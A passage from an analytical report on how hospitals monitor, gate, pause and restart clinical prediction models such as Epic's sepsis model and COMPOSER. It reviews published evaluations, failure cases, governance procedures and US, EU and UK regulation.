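*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson and colleagues, gives one of two explanations for the alerts. It calls them spurious and attributes them to dataset shift. Before the pandemic, fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but in April 2020 it often meant COVID-19. The letter doesn't report how many alerts there were or how many were wrong.

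Wong and colleagues suggest that the patients were sicker. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many patients unlikely to set off an alert, and more than a quarter of those hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts can't show whether the extra alerts were correct.

Cancelled operations can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count had had an alert, the same 953 alerts a day would have covered 14% of the remaining patients, not the observed 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those they replaced, or from false alarms.

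Singh is an author of both papers, and Piatek reports him giving both explanations. Both could be true. The formal definition of sepsis does not require a bacterial infection, so a patient whose organs are failing because of COVID-19 may have sepsis, and the alert would be correct. But Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. A correct alert that prompts a nurse to ask for antibiotics may do little for a patient with a virus.

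The hospital could justify the pause on workload alone. The pause did patients little harm if most of the extra alerts were false, but if they reflected real illness, the hospital lost its alerts just as more patients needed them. Neither paper reports how many sepsis cases staff recognised late during the pause, so readers cannot tell from them whether it did more good than harm.

According to the letter, the hospital's committee decided to "decommission" the model, but the alerts later returned. In their 2026 validation of version 2, Wong and colleagues state that all four health systems they studied, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new one. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024. Neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study describes how the hospital decided to resume the alerts or mentions retraining the model.

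### A model that was weak before the pandemic

Michigan's model had performed poorly even before its patients changed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model sent alerts during 6,971 of these stays. Only 183 of the patients with an alert had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

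Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan team's result differed mostly because of definitions. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores calculated after a clinician had acted. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports a similar result from a study of 77,000 adults at the same health system. The model appeared accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when their doctors already suspected it.

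This matters for the treatment check in the hypothetical gate, which withholds the score once a patient is on intravenous antibiotics for a suspected infection. The check would rightly remove many of this model's predictions that look most accurate, but it would leave the hospital with a weak model.

A drift check would not have exposed the problem, because the share of patients with an alert at the 24 hospitals stayed between 9% and 10% in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. The result of an AUC check would have depended on the baseline. Under the rule for the cancer-care model, which allows a fall of 0.10, a hospital that started from its own AUC of 0.63 would accept one as low as 0.53, barely better than chance. If it started from Epic's lowest figure of 0.76, the limit would be 0.66 and the model would fail on the first day. Hospitals therefore need a minimum performance standard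 as well as a limit on change. Otherwise, a hospital that ends a pause when alerts return to their usual level may restore a model whose alerts are wrong 88% of the time.

Replacing the model helped more than monitoring it could have. In the 2026 validation, version 2 outperformed the original at all four health systems, with an AUC of 0.82 at Michigan. At the threshold that caught 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, 13% of alerts were correct, compared with 12% in the 2021 study. Version 2 catches more cases with a similar share of false alerts, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

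### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. Its conformal gate labelled unfamiliar patients "indeterminate". Other rules blocked the alert if the patient was receiving comfort care, had already started the hospital's standard sepsis treatment or was no longer in the emergency nurses' care. After a nurse answered "no infection suspected", the system sent no alerts about that patient for eight hours. The other two possible answers, that treatment was under way or that the nurse would tell a doctor immediately, suppressed alerts for 12 hours.

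Nurses received few sepsis alerts and took them seriously. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% without answering, and in more than half of their answers they said they would tell a doctor immediately.

The study covers 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the launch and 1,152 from the five months after it. The reported fall in deaths of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) is measured against a forecast. A statistical model, fitted to the earlier months and adjusted for factors such as season and COVID-19, predicted that 11.4% of the later patients would die in hospital, and 9.5% did. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points, more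 than half of the reported benefit, depend on the model's prediction of a rise that did not happen. Expecting a rise was reasonable, because the later period ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter.

The number of patients counted as septic also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, so the number of deaths among them hardly changed, at about 0.74 a day before the launch and 0.75 after it. Winter may explain the extra patients. Alerts may also have led doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics for milder cases, which would then have met the study's definition of sepsis and lowered the death rate without any lives being saved. The patients' median organ-failure score was 2 in both periods, which counts against this second explanation, although the median could have stayed the same despite a modest number of extra milder cases.

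Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the before-and-after study can't show how much the conformal gate contributed, because the model and gate were introduced together. The later patients also had nurses who had received months of training and helped to refine the alert. The article does not report how many live predictions the gate withheld. Deaths fell significantly at the hospital serving poorer patients but not at the specialist centre, though both used the same gate.

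A fair test of the gate would run the same model on every shift but use the gate on only some of them. It would need many more than 1,152 patients, because that number was barely enough to detect an effect of the whole system.

The study also included only people who met the criteria for sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Like the tests on stored records, the study left out patients whose sepsis no one recognized. The alert appeared only for scores above the threshold, so a nurse who relied on alerts could not tell a patient with an indeterminate result from one at low risk.

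San Diego also had a model-level gate. A dashboard checked whether the median of every input stayed within set limits, and every two weeks the team reviewed the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value. A fall below set thresholds would have triggered retraining. Performance never fell that far, so the study provides no evidence on how well this arrangement handles a failing model.

### Silencing alerts by place and recent events

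RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, gated its alerts with simpler rules. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to become critically ill. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the system alerts a rapid response team, which comes to the bedside. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the system suppressed these alerts for patients who were in intensive care, were receiving comfort care, or had had a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the previous six hours. Each rule is based on the assumption that someone is already attending to the patient or that the alert would not change their care.

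*NEJM AI* published the results for RWJBarnabas Health's AI tool for detecting patient deterioration in July 2026. Choose New Jersey's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patient Deterioration* reports that, among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the tool's launch, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risks. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* adds that the share of these patients' stays that included a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, without a significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

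An odds ratio of 0.82 would lower a death rate of 23.1% to 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points, or about 14%. The 18% in that headline is the fall in the odds of death. The unadjusted fall in the death rate was 4.5 points, so differences between the earlier and later patients seem to account for roughly a quarter of it. The remaining effect would still be large for a hospital alert.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the alerts. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the rapid response team. The published figures also do not separate the effect of the suppression rules, because the hospitals did not switch them off for any group of patients. The riskiest rule is the one on recent alerts. A patient who has a sepsis alert at noon and begins to bleed internally at three would set off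 no deterioration alert until six. Only a log of the suppressed alerts could show how often this happens.

Comparing wards over the same months avoids some of the problems of a before-and-after study, because seasons and national changes in care affect both groups equally. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of this kind with 2,740 adults on four wards in New York. The system generated deterioration alerts for both groups but sent them to staff for only one. Patients in the other group received urgent help from the rapid response team if they met the usual criteria. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and they compared sending every alert with sending none. A hospital could adapt this design to test a gate by withholding only the doubtful alerts in one group and sending every alert in the other.

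Another option is a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this design to alerts from the same Epic index on four general medical units. The design would suit many gates because they also use fixed limits. If a gate withholds the sepsis score when a blood count is more than 24 hours old, the hospital can compare patients whose counts were 23 and 25 hours old. Their illnesses should be similar on average, but only the first group has a score. The comparison fails if staff repeat the test just before the limit for the patients who worry them most. It also provides little evidence about patients far from the limit, such as someone whose last blood count was three days ago.

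### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

In the IDx-DR trial, the image check left about 4% of participants without a result after retries. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a similar check in ordinary use. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to screen eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy. The system gave no result when a photograph was too poor to grade.

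The eye-screening system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves. When an image was rejected, the patient was referred to an eye specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital and losing a day's work.

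Rejecting poor images made sense for the model's accuracy, but a rejected image could be worse for the patient than a doubtful answer, particularly if the journey was too expensive to make. In the clinic rule from the theory section, this raises c, the loss from withholding, which can differ between two clinics that use identical software. A strict gate is easier to justify at a clinic with a visiting specialist than at one hours from the nearest eye hospital.

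The rejection rate is based on images and the IDx-DR figure on people, so they aren't directly comparable. Observation and interviews can show why a gate rejects so many images, but not how many of the rejected eyes had disease. That would require a specialist to examine everyone whose images the system rejected, and a record of how many patients missed their referral.

### Faults in the data feed

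Clinicians may miss a broken data feed, which is harder to see than poor lighting. A feed broke in 2022 during a 77-day silent trial of a cancer-care model at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The model used hospital record data to predict which patients with breast, prostate or related cancers would visit the emergency department within 30 days.

The model's developers, George, Ellis and colleagues, describe two kinds of measure in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*. Leading indicators, available as soon as the model runs, include the number of predictions, the amount of missing data, the population stability index (PSI) of the inputs and the average predicted risk. Lagging indicators, such as the AUC, are available only after the 30-day outcome period ends.

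In the weeks of 16 and 23 May, the number of predictions dropped sharply, the average predicted risk fell and the PSI jumped. The team traced all three to outages in the feeds from the hospital record and worked with the hospital's data staff to fix them. George and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem from performance measures alone. Those measures could not have covered the affected predictions until mid-June.

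The fall in predicted risk is the most worrying change. The program replaced missing values with zeros, so a patient with no recent results may have looked like one with nothing wrong. A patient-level check for missing inputs would have withheld these scores at once. With weekly monitoring, the fault lasted about two weeks. That delay might be tolerable for a 30-day prediction but not for a sepsis score.

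The lagging indicators were less reassuring than the paper's summary suggests. The AUC fell from 0.80 in testing to 0.76 in the live period, and from 0.81 to 0.71 among Hispanic patients. That fall of 0.10 is at the limit the team had set for investigating the model, but the confidence interval for the 0.71 runs from 0.66 to 0.76, so the true fall could be as small as 0.05 or as large as 0.15. The trial shows that the indicators can reveal a fault, but not whether catching it protects patients, because clinicians never saw the output.

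Mayo Clinic has monitored a model in live use for longer. Control Tower, which it introduced in 2018, identifies hospital patients who may need palliative care, and the palliative care team sees the scores. Faust, Wilson and colleagues, in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024), describe two years of monitoring. Four analysts take turns of a month each. Every Monday and Thursday, the analyst on duty spends five to ten minutes checking the predicted risks, the 126 inputs and the number of predictions. They report the model's state to clinicians with a colour:

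| Colour | Meaning | Instruction to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Working normally | None |
| Green | Minor change in layout | None |
| Yellow | Possible loss of accuracy, such as day-old scores | Use at your discretion |
| Red | Serious error, such as an input missing entirely | Do not use until fixed |

Yellow is a form of advisory mode for the whole model. Red means staff should stop using the tool, but a message does not by itself remove the scores from the screen, so the pause works only if everyone reads the message. The published account does not report how often the team used each colour or whether clinicians complied. The schedule also leaves gaps, so the team may not find a fault until Monday if it begins after Thursday's check and produces no error message.

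Faust and colleagues list 14 errors between August 2019 and May 2023, collected from old emails. Thirteen were faults in servers, databases or software, such as an expired certificate or a server restart that nobody had told the team about. The other was a change in the data. The model appeared to be receiving fewer and fewer troponin results because the laboratory had adopted a new code that the program did not recognise, and the team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. A list of approved codes, like the one in the hypothetical sepsis gate, could have revealed the change when the first result arrived under the new code. The 14 errors are a convenience sample, so they can't establish how often each kind of fault occurs, and the team was more likely to write emails about a crashed server than about a slow loss of accuracy.

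Such a loss would have been hard to detect. The team had planned to record which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority, so they monitored predicted risks instead. They report that the average risk rose by 0.005% a day and call the trend functionally small. If the figure is in percentage points, the rise adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which is a lot for a model that gives most patients a risk close to zero. Without outcome data, the team could not tell whether patients had become sicker or the model had drifted.

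Gating depends on staffing as well as statistics. During the pandemic, Mayo put some of its IT staff on leave, and repairs that normally took a day took up to a week. A gate that withholds scores until someone fixes the fault would have withheld them for up to a week.

Incident reports suggest that problems with input data are common in other devices too. In *More than Algorithms*, Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events reported to FDA that involved medical devices using machine learning. Input data problems contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in using the device accounted for only 7%, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm. The frequency of data problems supports checking inputs before building more elaborate statistical gates. Since a gate changes how clinicians use the device, the greater risk of harm from mistakes in use is a reason to test how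 they respond to a blocked or flagged output.

The reports can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times the devices ran without trouble. The reports also depend on someone noticing a problem and linking it to the device, which is unlikely when a gate wrongly withholds an alert.

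## Governance documents and surveys: who may pause a model and how it returns

The published accounts of the Michigan pause do not explain how the hospital decided to bring its sepsis alerts back. A hospital can settle this before launch by writing down who may stop a model and on what grounds, what staff should do without it, and what must happen before it returns.

Four documents supply most of a procedure for pausing a model and returning it to use. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*, describe a programme that Duke's hospitals have run since January 2021. A checklist by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, lists changes that can impair a model's performance and who should watch for each. Feng and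 colleagues propose a permanent hospital unit for the quality of algorithms, called an AI-QI (quality improvement) unit. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, propose repeated local testing. None of the four compares patients at hospitals with and without a pause procedure, so the case for each step rests on reasoning and known failures.

### A procedure for the sepsis score

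The table applies these ideas to the hypothetical hospital. The times are illustrative.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owners | A named sepsis doctor and a named engineer, each with a deputy |
| Authority to pause | Either owner, the on-call engineer or the senior nurse on duty, alone and at any hour |
| Trigger | Any "pause" limit in the gate or the monitoring rules; any report of serious harm; a suspected fault that nobody can explain within an hour |
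| Notice | A message in place of every score within 15 minutes; a page to the nurse in charge of each ward; a reminder at each shift change |
| Fallback | Nurses add up a simple early-warning score from vital signs at every round |
| Log | Who paused the model, when and why; every score shown during the fault; every score calculated during the pause |
| Review | Both owners within 24 hours; the governance committee within a week |
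| Restart | Cause found and fixed, local tests passed, silent period completed, both owners' signatures |

### Who can stop the model

One person can pause the model, but restarting it takes two because the consequences differ. If the hospital has 100 new stays a day, about two septic patients would miss a correct alert during an unnecessary 24-hour pause, at the Boston rates. That seems acceptable in exchange for letting a nurse act on a suspicion at 3 a.m. But about two more patients would miss an alert each day the pause continued, so the owners have to review it quickly.

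A committee that meets monthly would take about two weeks, on average, to reach a new fault, which is too slow for pausing a model. Committees are better at setting the rules in advance, since that needs several kinds of expertise. Feng and colleagues want clinicians, administrators, IT staff, statisticians and the model's developers to work together on quality. *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Montefiore Health System in New York began with a small decision-making group for speed, but brought its clinical and financial staff together after they reached different conclusions.

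*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for governing medical AI tools, also calls for both a clinical and a technical owner. The technical owner can tell whether a data feed has failed, and the clinical owner knows how losing the score would affect the wards. Without named owners, each group can reasonably assume that another is monitoring the model. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls this gap in assigning and carrying out responsibilities an "accountability vacuum", which can exist even where laws apply, and includes the Epic Sepsis Model among the cases.

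The hospital also needs a list of its models, because staff can't pause a model they don't know is running. Duke's programme, ABCDS Oversight (for Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support), was managing 52 models when Bedoya and colleagues described it. If each model took five to ten minutes to check twice a week, as Mayo's Control Tower did, the checks alone would take 9 to 17 hours a week. A smaller hospital may have fewer models, but it may also have nobody with time to check them.

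### When to use the authority

Hellmeier and colleagues list three kinds of trigger for retesting a model: a fixed schedule, an event such as a safety incident or a change of procedure, and a signal from continuous monitoring. They suggest testing often at first and less often once the hospital knows how fast local conditions change. They expect clinicians to be the first to notice most of these events.

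The checklist by Finlayson and colleagues therefore gives ward staff their own tasks. When a hospital updates its record system, the committee checks that each input still comes from the right field, and clinicians report any model that begins to behave differently for some group of patients. The IT department flags every hospital-wide change that affects a model's inputs. In one of the checklist's examples, a model that predicts deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly after a hospital changed its data software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

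Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee, co-wrote the checklist. Yet the checklist mentions temporary deactivation only as a possible response to unexpected events such as a pandemic. It gives no rule for who may order deactivation or when the model may return. It is mainly useful for spotting a problem early.

How urgently to act depends on the kind of change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK device regulator. The group would judge drift by its speed, size, cause and likely harm, with one threshold for a warning and a higher one for action. A sudden, large change in a triage tool might justify suspending it at once, while a slow, small change in a screening tool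 could wait for routine recalibration. Even a model that has unexpectedly improved should be checked, since something must have changed.

One of the group's examples shows why the trigger should not depend on a change to the model. A software update to mammography machines slightly changed the images, and an AI system for breast screening then recalled three times as many women, even though the model itself had not changed.

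Rotalinti and colleagues give no numerical thresholds because the acceptable risk depends on what the tool does. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, leaves the question of which metrics should trigger action to future research. Hospitals will have to set their own limits for now.

### Working without the model

The notice of a pause, like the message for a single withheld score, should tell the nurse what to do instead. The hospital should repeat the notice at shift changes, because the night staff may not have seen the first one. Staff also need to hear when the model returns, or some will go on ignoring it.

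The fallback must not depend on the same broken data. A simpler score that the computer calculates from the failed laboratory feed would fail too, which is a good reason to choose one that nurses can add up by hand. The hospital can use old records to count how many septic patients the simpler score would have caught. It should also have each ward work without the model for an occasional shift, because a form that nobody has filled in for two years may not work well when staff need it at night.

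In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (November 2026), Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues discuss AI judges, which are models that grade another AI system's output against written criteria. A judge may, for example, stop a draft clinical note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Switching off a judge that starts to behave oddly may remove a safeguard, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend verifying the fallback before release.

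They recommend this but report no test of it, though the logic holds for any gate. Suppose the sepsis gate begins to reject every patient's identity, and an engineer switches it off to get the scores back. The model then runs with no checks, and the three-year-old gets a score. This is worse than an ordinary fail-open fault because the engineer believes the problem is solved. The engineer should pause the model's output before working on the gate.

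Links between models can have similar unexpected effects. At RWJBarnabas Health, a sepsis alert silences deterioration alerts for the same patient for six hours. If a sepsis model under such a rule raised many false alerts, it would also suppress correct deterioration alerts. Pausing the sepsis model would restore them, perhaps many at once on a busy ward. A model's owners should therefore keep a list of every rule that uses its output.

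The log lets the hospital find patients the fault has already affected. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide to governing AI in institutions, notes that an institution that shuts off a failing tool rarely knows how long the tool had been underperforming or how many people it affected. If the laboratory feed failed six hours before anyone noticed, staff should reassess every patient who had a low score based on filled-in results during those hours, because stopping the model does not help those patients.

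Once the inputs are reliable again, the model should keep calculating scores in silent mode while it remains paused. The owners can then see which patients would have had an alert. If staff recognised any of these patients late, the hospital learns something about the possible harm of pausing.

### Bringing the model back

Before a paused model can restart, the team must first explain why its performance fell. Feng and colleagues recommend using a fishbone diagram, a standard tool in hospital quality work. The head of the fish is the fall in performance, and each bone is a group of possible causes, such as changes in the inputs. The team can divide the inputs further, for instance by measuring device, and should start with those that influence the score most.

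Hellmeier and colleagues instead describe a cycle of repeating validation and fine-tuning (REVAFT), designed to work without finding the cause of a drop in performance. If performance falls below a set threshold, the maker retrains the model on recent local data and the cycle continues. They argue that developers cannot foresee every cause, so a method that works only for known causes leaves patients exposed to the rest.

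That argument is persuasive for slow changes with many small causes, but it can go wrong when the data are broken. Suppose a laboratory gives creatinine a new code, and the program fills the gap with a typical value for every patient. A model retrained on those records would stop using creatinine to tell patients apart, and would still not account for kidney failure after an engineer restored the link. In the checklist's intensive care example, the developers recovered the model's performance by changing how it received inputs. It is therefore sensible to rule out data faults before any retraining. If the team still can't find a cause, the model could return, but only after stricter tests.

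The second condition is local revalidation, which takes longer the more certainty the hospital wants. To measure a sensitivity of about 62% to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs about 90 septic patients. At the Boston rate, that means about 2,750 stays, or four weeks at 100 stays a day. During those four weeks, about 56 septic patients would miss a correct alert. Insisting on a narrower margin lengthens the pause, which can easily do more harm than the original fault did.

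The length of the silent period should therefore depend on why the model was paused. If a laboratory code changed, the team can test the repaired program on stored records with known outcomes, then run it silently for a few days to check that live values arrive correctly. If the disease or its treatment has changed, old records are a poor guide and the longer wait may be unavoidable. If the model still gives some benefit, its owners could shorten the silent period by showing the score again with a warning while they collect the remaining cases.

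During a silent period, nobody acts on the alerts, so the recorded accuracy needs no correction for treatment prompted by the model, as it would in ordinary monitoring. The hospital should save these results as a baseline for when the model is live.

According to *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, success in silent mode does not by itself justify turning a tool on. The paper calls for acceptance criteria chosen in advance, a way to roll back and a record of unresolved risks. A hospital might resume alerts on two wards and wait a week before adding the others, to see how staff react.

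As the last condition for returning a model to use, the two owners should sign the decision and record the version, the test results and the date of the next review. Software such as AEGIS can classify new versions as passing or failing, but it can't be responsible for the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends treating every update as a formal change, with a version number, documented approval and the ability to undo it.

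### Duties of makers and duties of hospitals

Most binding rules apply to the manufacturer, but a pause usually has to happen at the hospital. Market authorisation also leaves much untested. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Studies that the search could not link to a device would raise these numbers, but most devices would probably still lack such evidence.

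US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. FDA explains its interpretation of the exemption in guidance revised in January 2026. According to *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, the Epic Sepsis Model reached hospitals as decision-support software without FDA clearance, so only the hospitals' own governance applied to it. The ImmunoScore did need authorisation, but the conditions of that authorisation include no rule for pausing the model.

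FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans deals with updates. In 2022, Feng and colleagues described the usual arrangement as a "locked" model, which nobody may modify after approval. This prevents bad updates but lets performance decay. A change control plan lets a maker get certain future changes authorised in advance. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that the plan sets out the changes, how the maker will validate them and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. The plan therefore helps with repairing a model, but a hospital does not need one to stop using a device.

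The EU's AI Act addresses stopping more directly. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene and stop them safely. Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, requires organisations that use such systems to follow the maker's instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must also suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities.

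These duties are not yet in force. Before the latest change, Rotalinti and colleagues expected the Act's requirements to take effect in stages up to August 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

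Six months of logs is also a weak minimum for a sepsis model. At 100 stays a day, the logs would include about 600 septic patients, enough to measure overall sensitivity but not to show a slow decline over several years. Hospitals should keep the scores longer if privacy law allows it.

According to Rotalinti and colleagues, UK device law requires makers to show that a device performs as intended throughout its life, and regulators normally rely on makers' surveillance and on audits rather than monitoring each device themselves. Drift can also breach data protection law if it makes a system's results unfair to some patients. Separately, an NHS clinical safety standard, DCB0160, requires hospitals in England to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards for the software they deploy. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers makers. The hospital's hazard log would be a natural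 place to record the pause procedure.

Several other documents are advisory. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with CHAI in September 2025 that recommends ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework in October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. The framework is not binding, as Kallur notes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A separate AMA brief, reported by Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, likewise gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities.

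| Document | Status | Duty of makers | Duty of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | Binding | Meet the conditions for that device | – |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Advice | Specify future changes, tests and reversals | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once in force | Make it possible to stop the system | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding once in force | – | Monitor, keep logs and suspend risky use |
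| UK device law | Binding | Show that the device works throughout its life | – |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Binding in England | Manage clinical risk in the product | Manage clinical risk in its use |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Advice | – | Monitor quality and report safety events |
| AMA framework | Advice | Accountable for what they control | Accountable for what they control |

The rules on automated gates are less developed. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA is still requesting comments, in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, on how developers should evaluate a machine that supervises another one.

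### Models that hospitals cannot inspect

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 79% of the US hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 used models from the company that supplied their record system. Hospitals and vendors disagree about how much the vendor should reveal.

A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) describes critics' complaint that health systems can do little to assess a model before deploying it if its design and validation data are proprietary, and so take on a risk they cannot measure. The column advises research organisations to demand validation documents and a contractual right to audit, and this advice would suit hospitals too.

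Hellmeier and colleagues argue that a hospital may be able to stop a device that performs badly but cannot retune it, because only the maker has the technical access and any change has regulatory consequences. Three of the four authors work for a company that makes such devices, so they have an interest in this division of labour, but it is a fair description of how regulated devices work. Hellmeier and colleagues also note that the first Epic model let hospitals set the alert threshold but gave them little room to adapt the model to local patients.

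Deciding whether to pause a model depends less on access to its inner workings than either side tends to suggest. The Michigan team compared the first Epic model's scores with patients' outcomes and found that it performed poorly. Explaining the failure was harder. The model appears to have used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, which made some of its alerts useless because the doctor already suspected an infection. A list of the model's inputs would have revealed this from the start.

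Hospitals could therefore ask for a short set of contract terms:

- a list of the model's inputs and the codes it expects for each
- notice before any update, and a version number that the gate can read
- a full export of scores, including those that staff never saw
- permission to test the model and publish the results
- a switch that the hospital controls

None of these would reveal the formula. The switch is the most important, because a hospital that has to phone the vendor to stop a model doesn't have the authority described in its own procedure. Hospitals will sometimes pause a sound model by mistake, as a vendor might reasonably point out. The 24-hour review protects against this better than making the switch hard to reach.

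### How many hospitals do this

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals reported using AI or predictive models. Of these, 61% had used data from their own health system to evaluate a model's accuracy, and 44% had used such data to check for bias. About four in ten of these hospitals therefore had no local measurement of accuracy against which to judge a later decline. Hospitals that built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to have done these tests. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), a US government data brief, reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

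These surveys probably overstate how prepared hospitals are. Respondents may count a single test before launch as evaluation, and they have little reason to report that nobody has checked the model since. Hospitals that do evaluate a model may also lack a plan to act on the results. A hospital could answer yes to every question about accuracy and bias and still have nobody on duty at night who knows how to stop the alerts.

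*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, though nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing. The researchers who did the review proposed a six-point checklist covering governance from design to maintenance. Yesil's article names neither the researchers nor the journal, so a reader can't easily check how they chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

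The article's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" goes further than the finding supports. A study of accuracy or deaths may leave out routine oversight even where it exists. Mayo's account of Control Tower appeared in 2024, about six years after the model's launch, and a reader of earlier papers might have assumed that nobody was checking it. Twelve studies is also a small number. Even if they were a random sample of deployments, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to about 22% of all deployments having one.

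Other evidence, however, suggests that working arrangements are uncommon. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 governance frameworks but describes implementations as rare. Its team had built one, so they had some reason to stress that rarity. At the Becker's panel, Montefiore's chief data and analytics officer, Sudipto Srivastava, said healthcare organisations are "really good at addition" and "really bad at subtraction". He was talking about retiring technology in general, but the same habit would make a hospital slow to pause a model.

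This may be starting to change. Bruce (2026), in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reported in September that Parkview Health and other US health systems now design a way to shut off an AI tool before they launch it. That is the right time, because engineers can test the switch while no patient depends on the model. However, the article relies on IT leaders' accounts of their own organisations, and leaders without such a plan are less likely to volunteer for an interview. It can't show how common the practice is, or whether anyone has used the switch.

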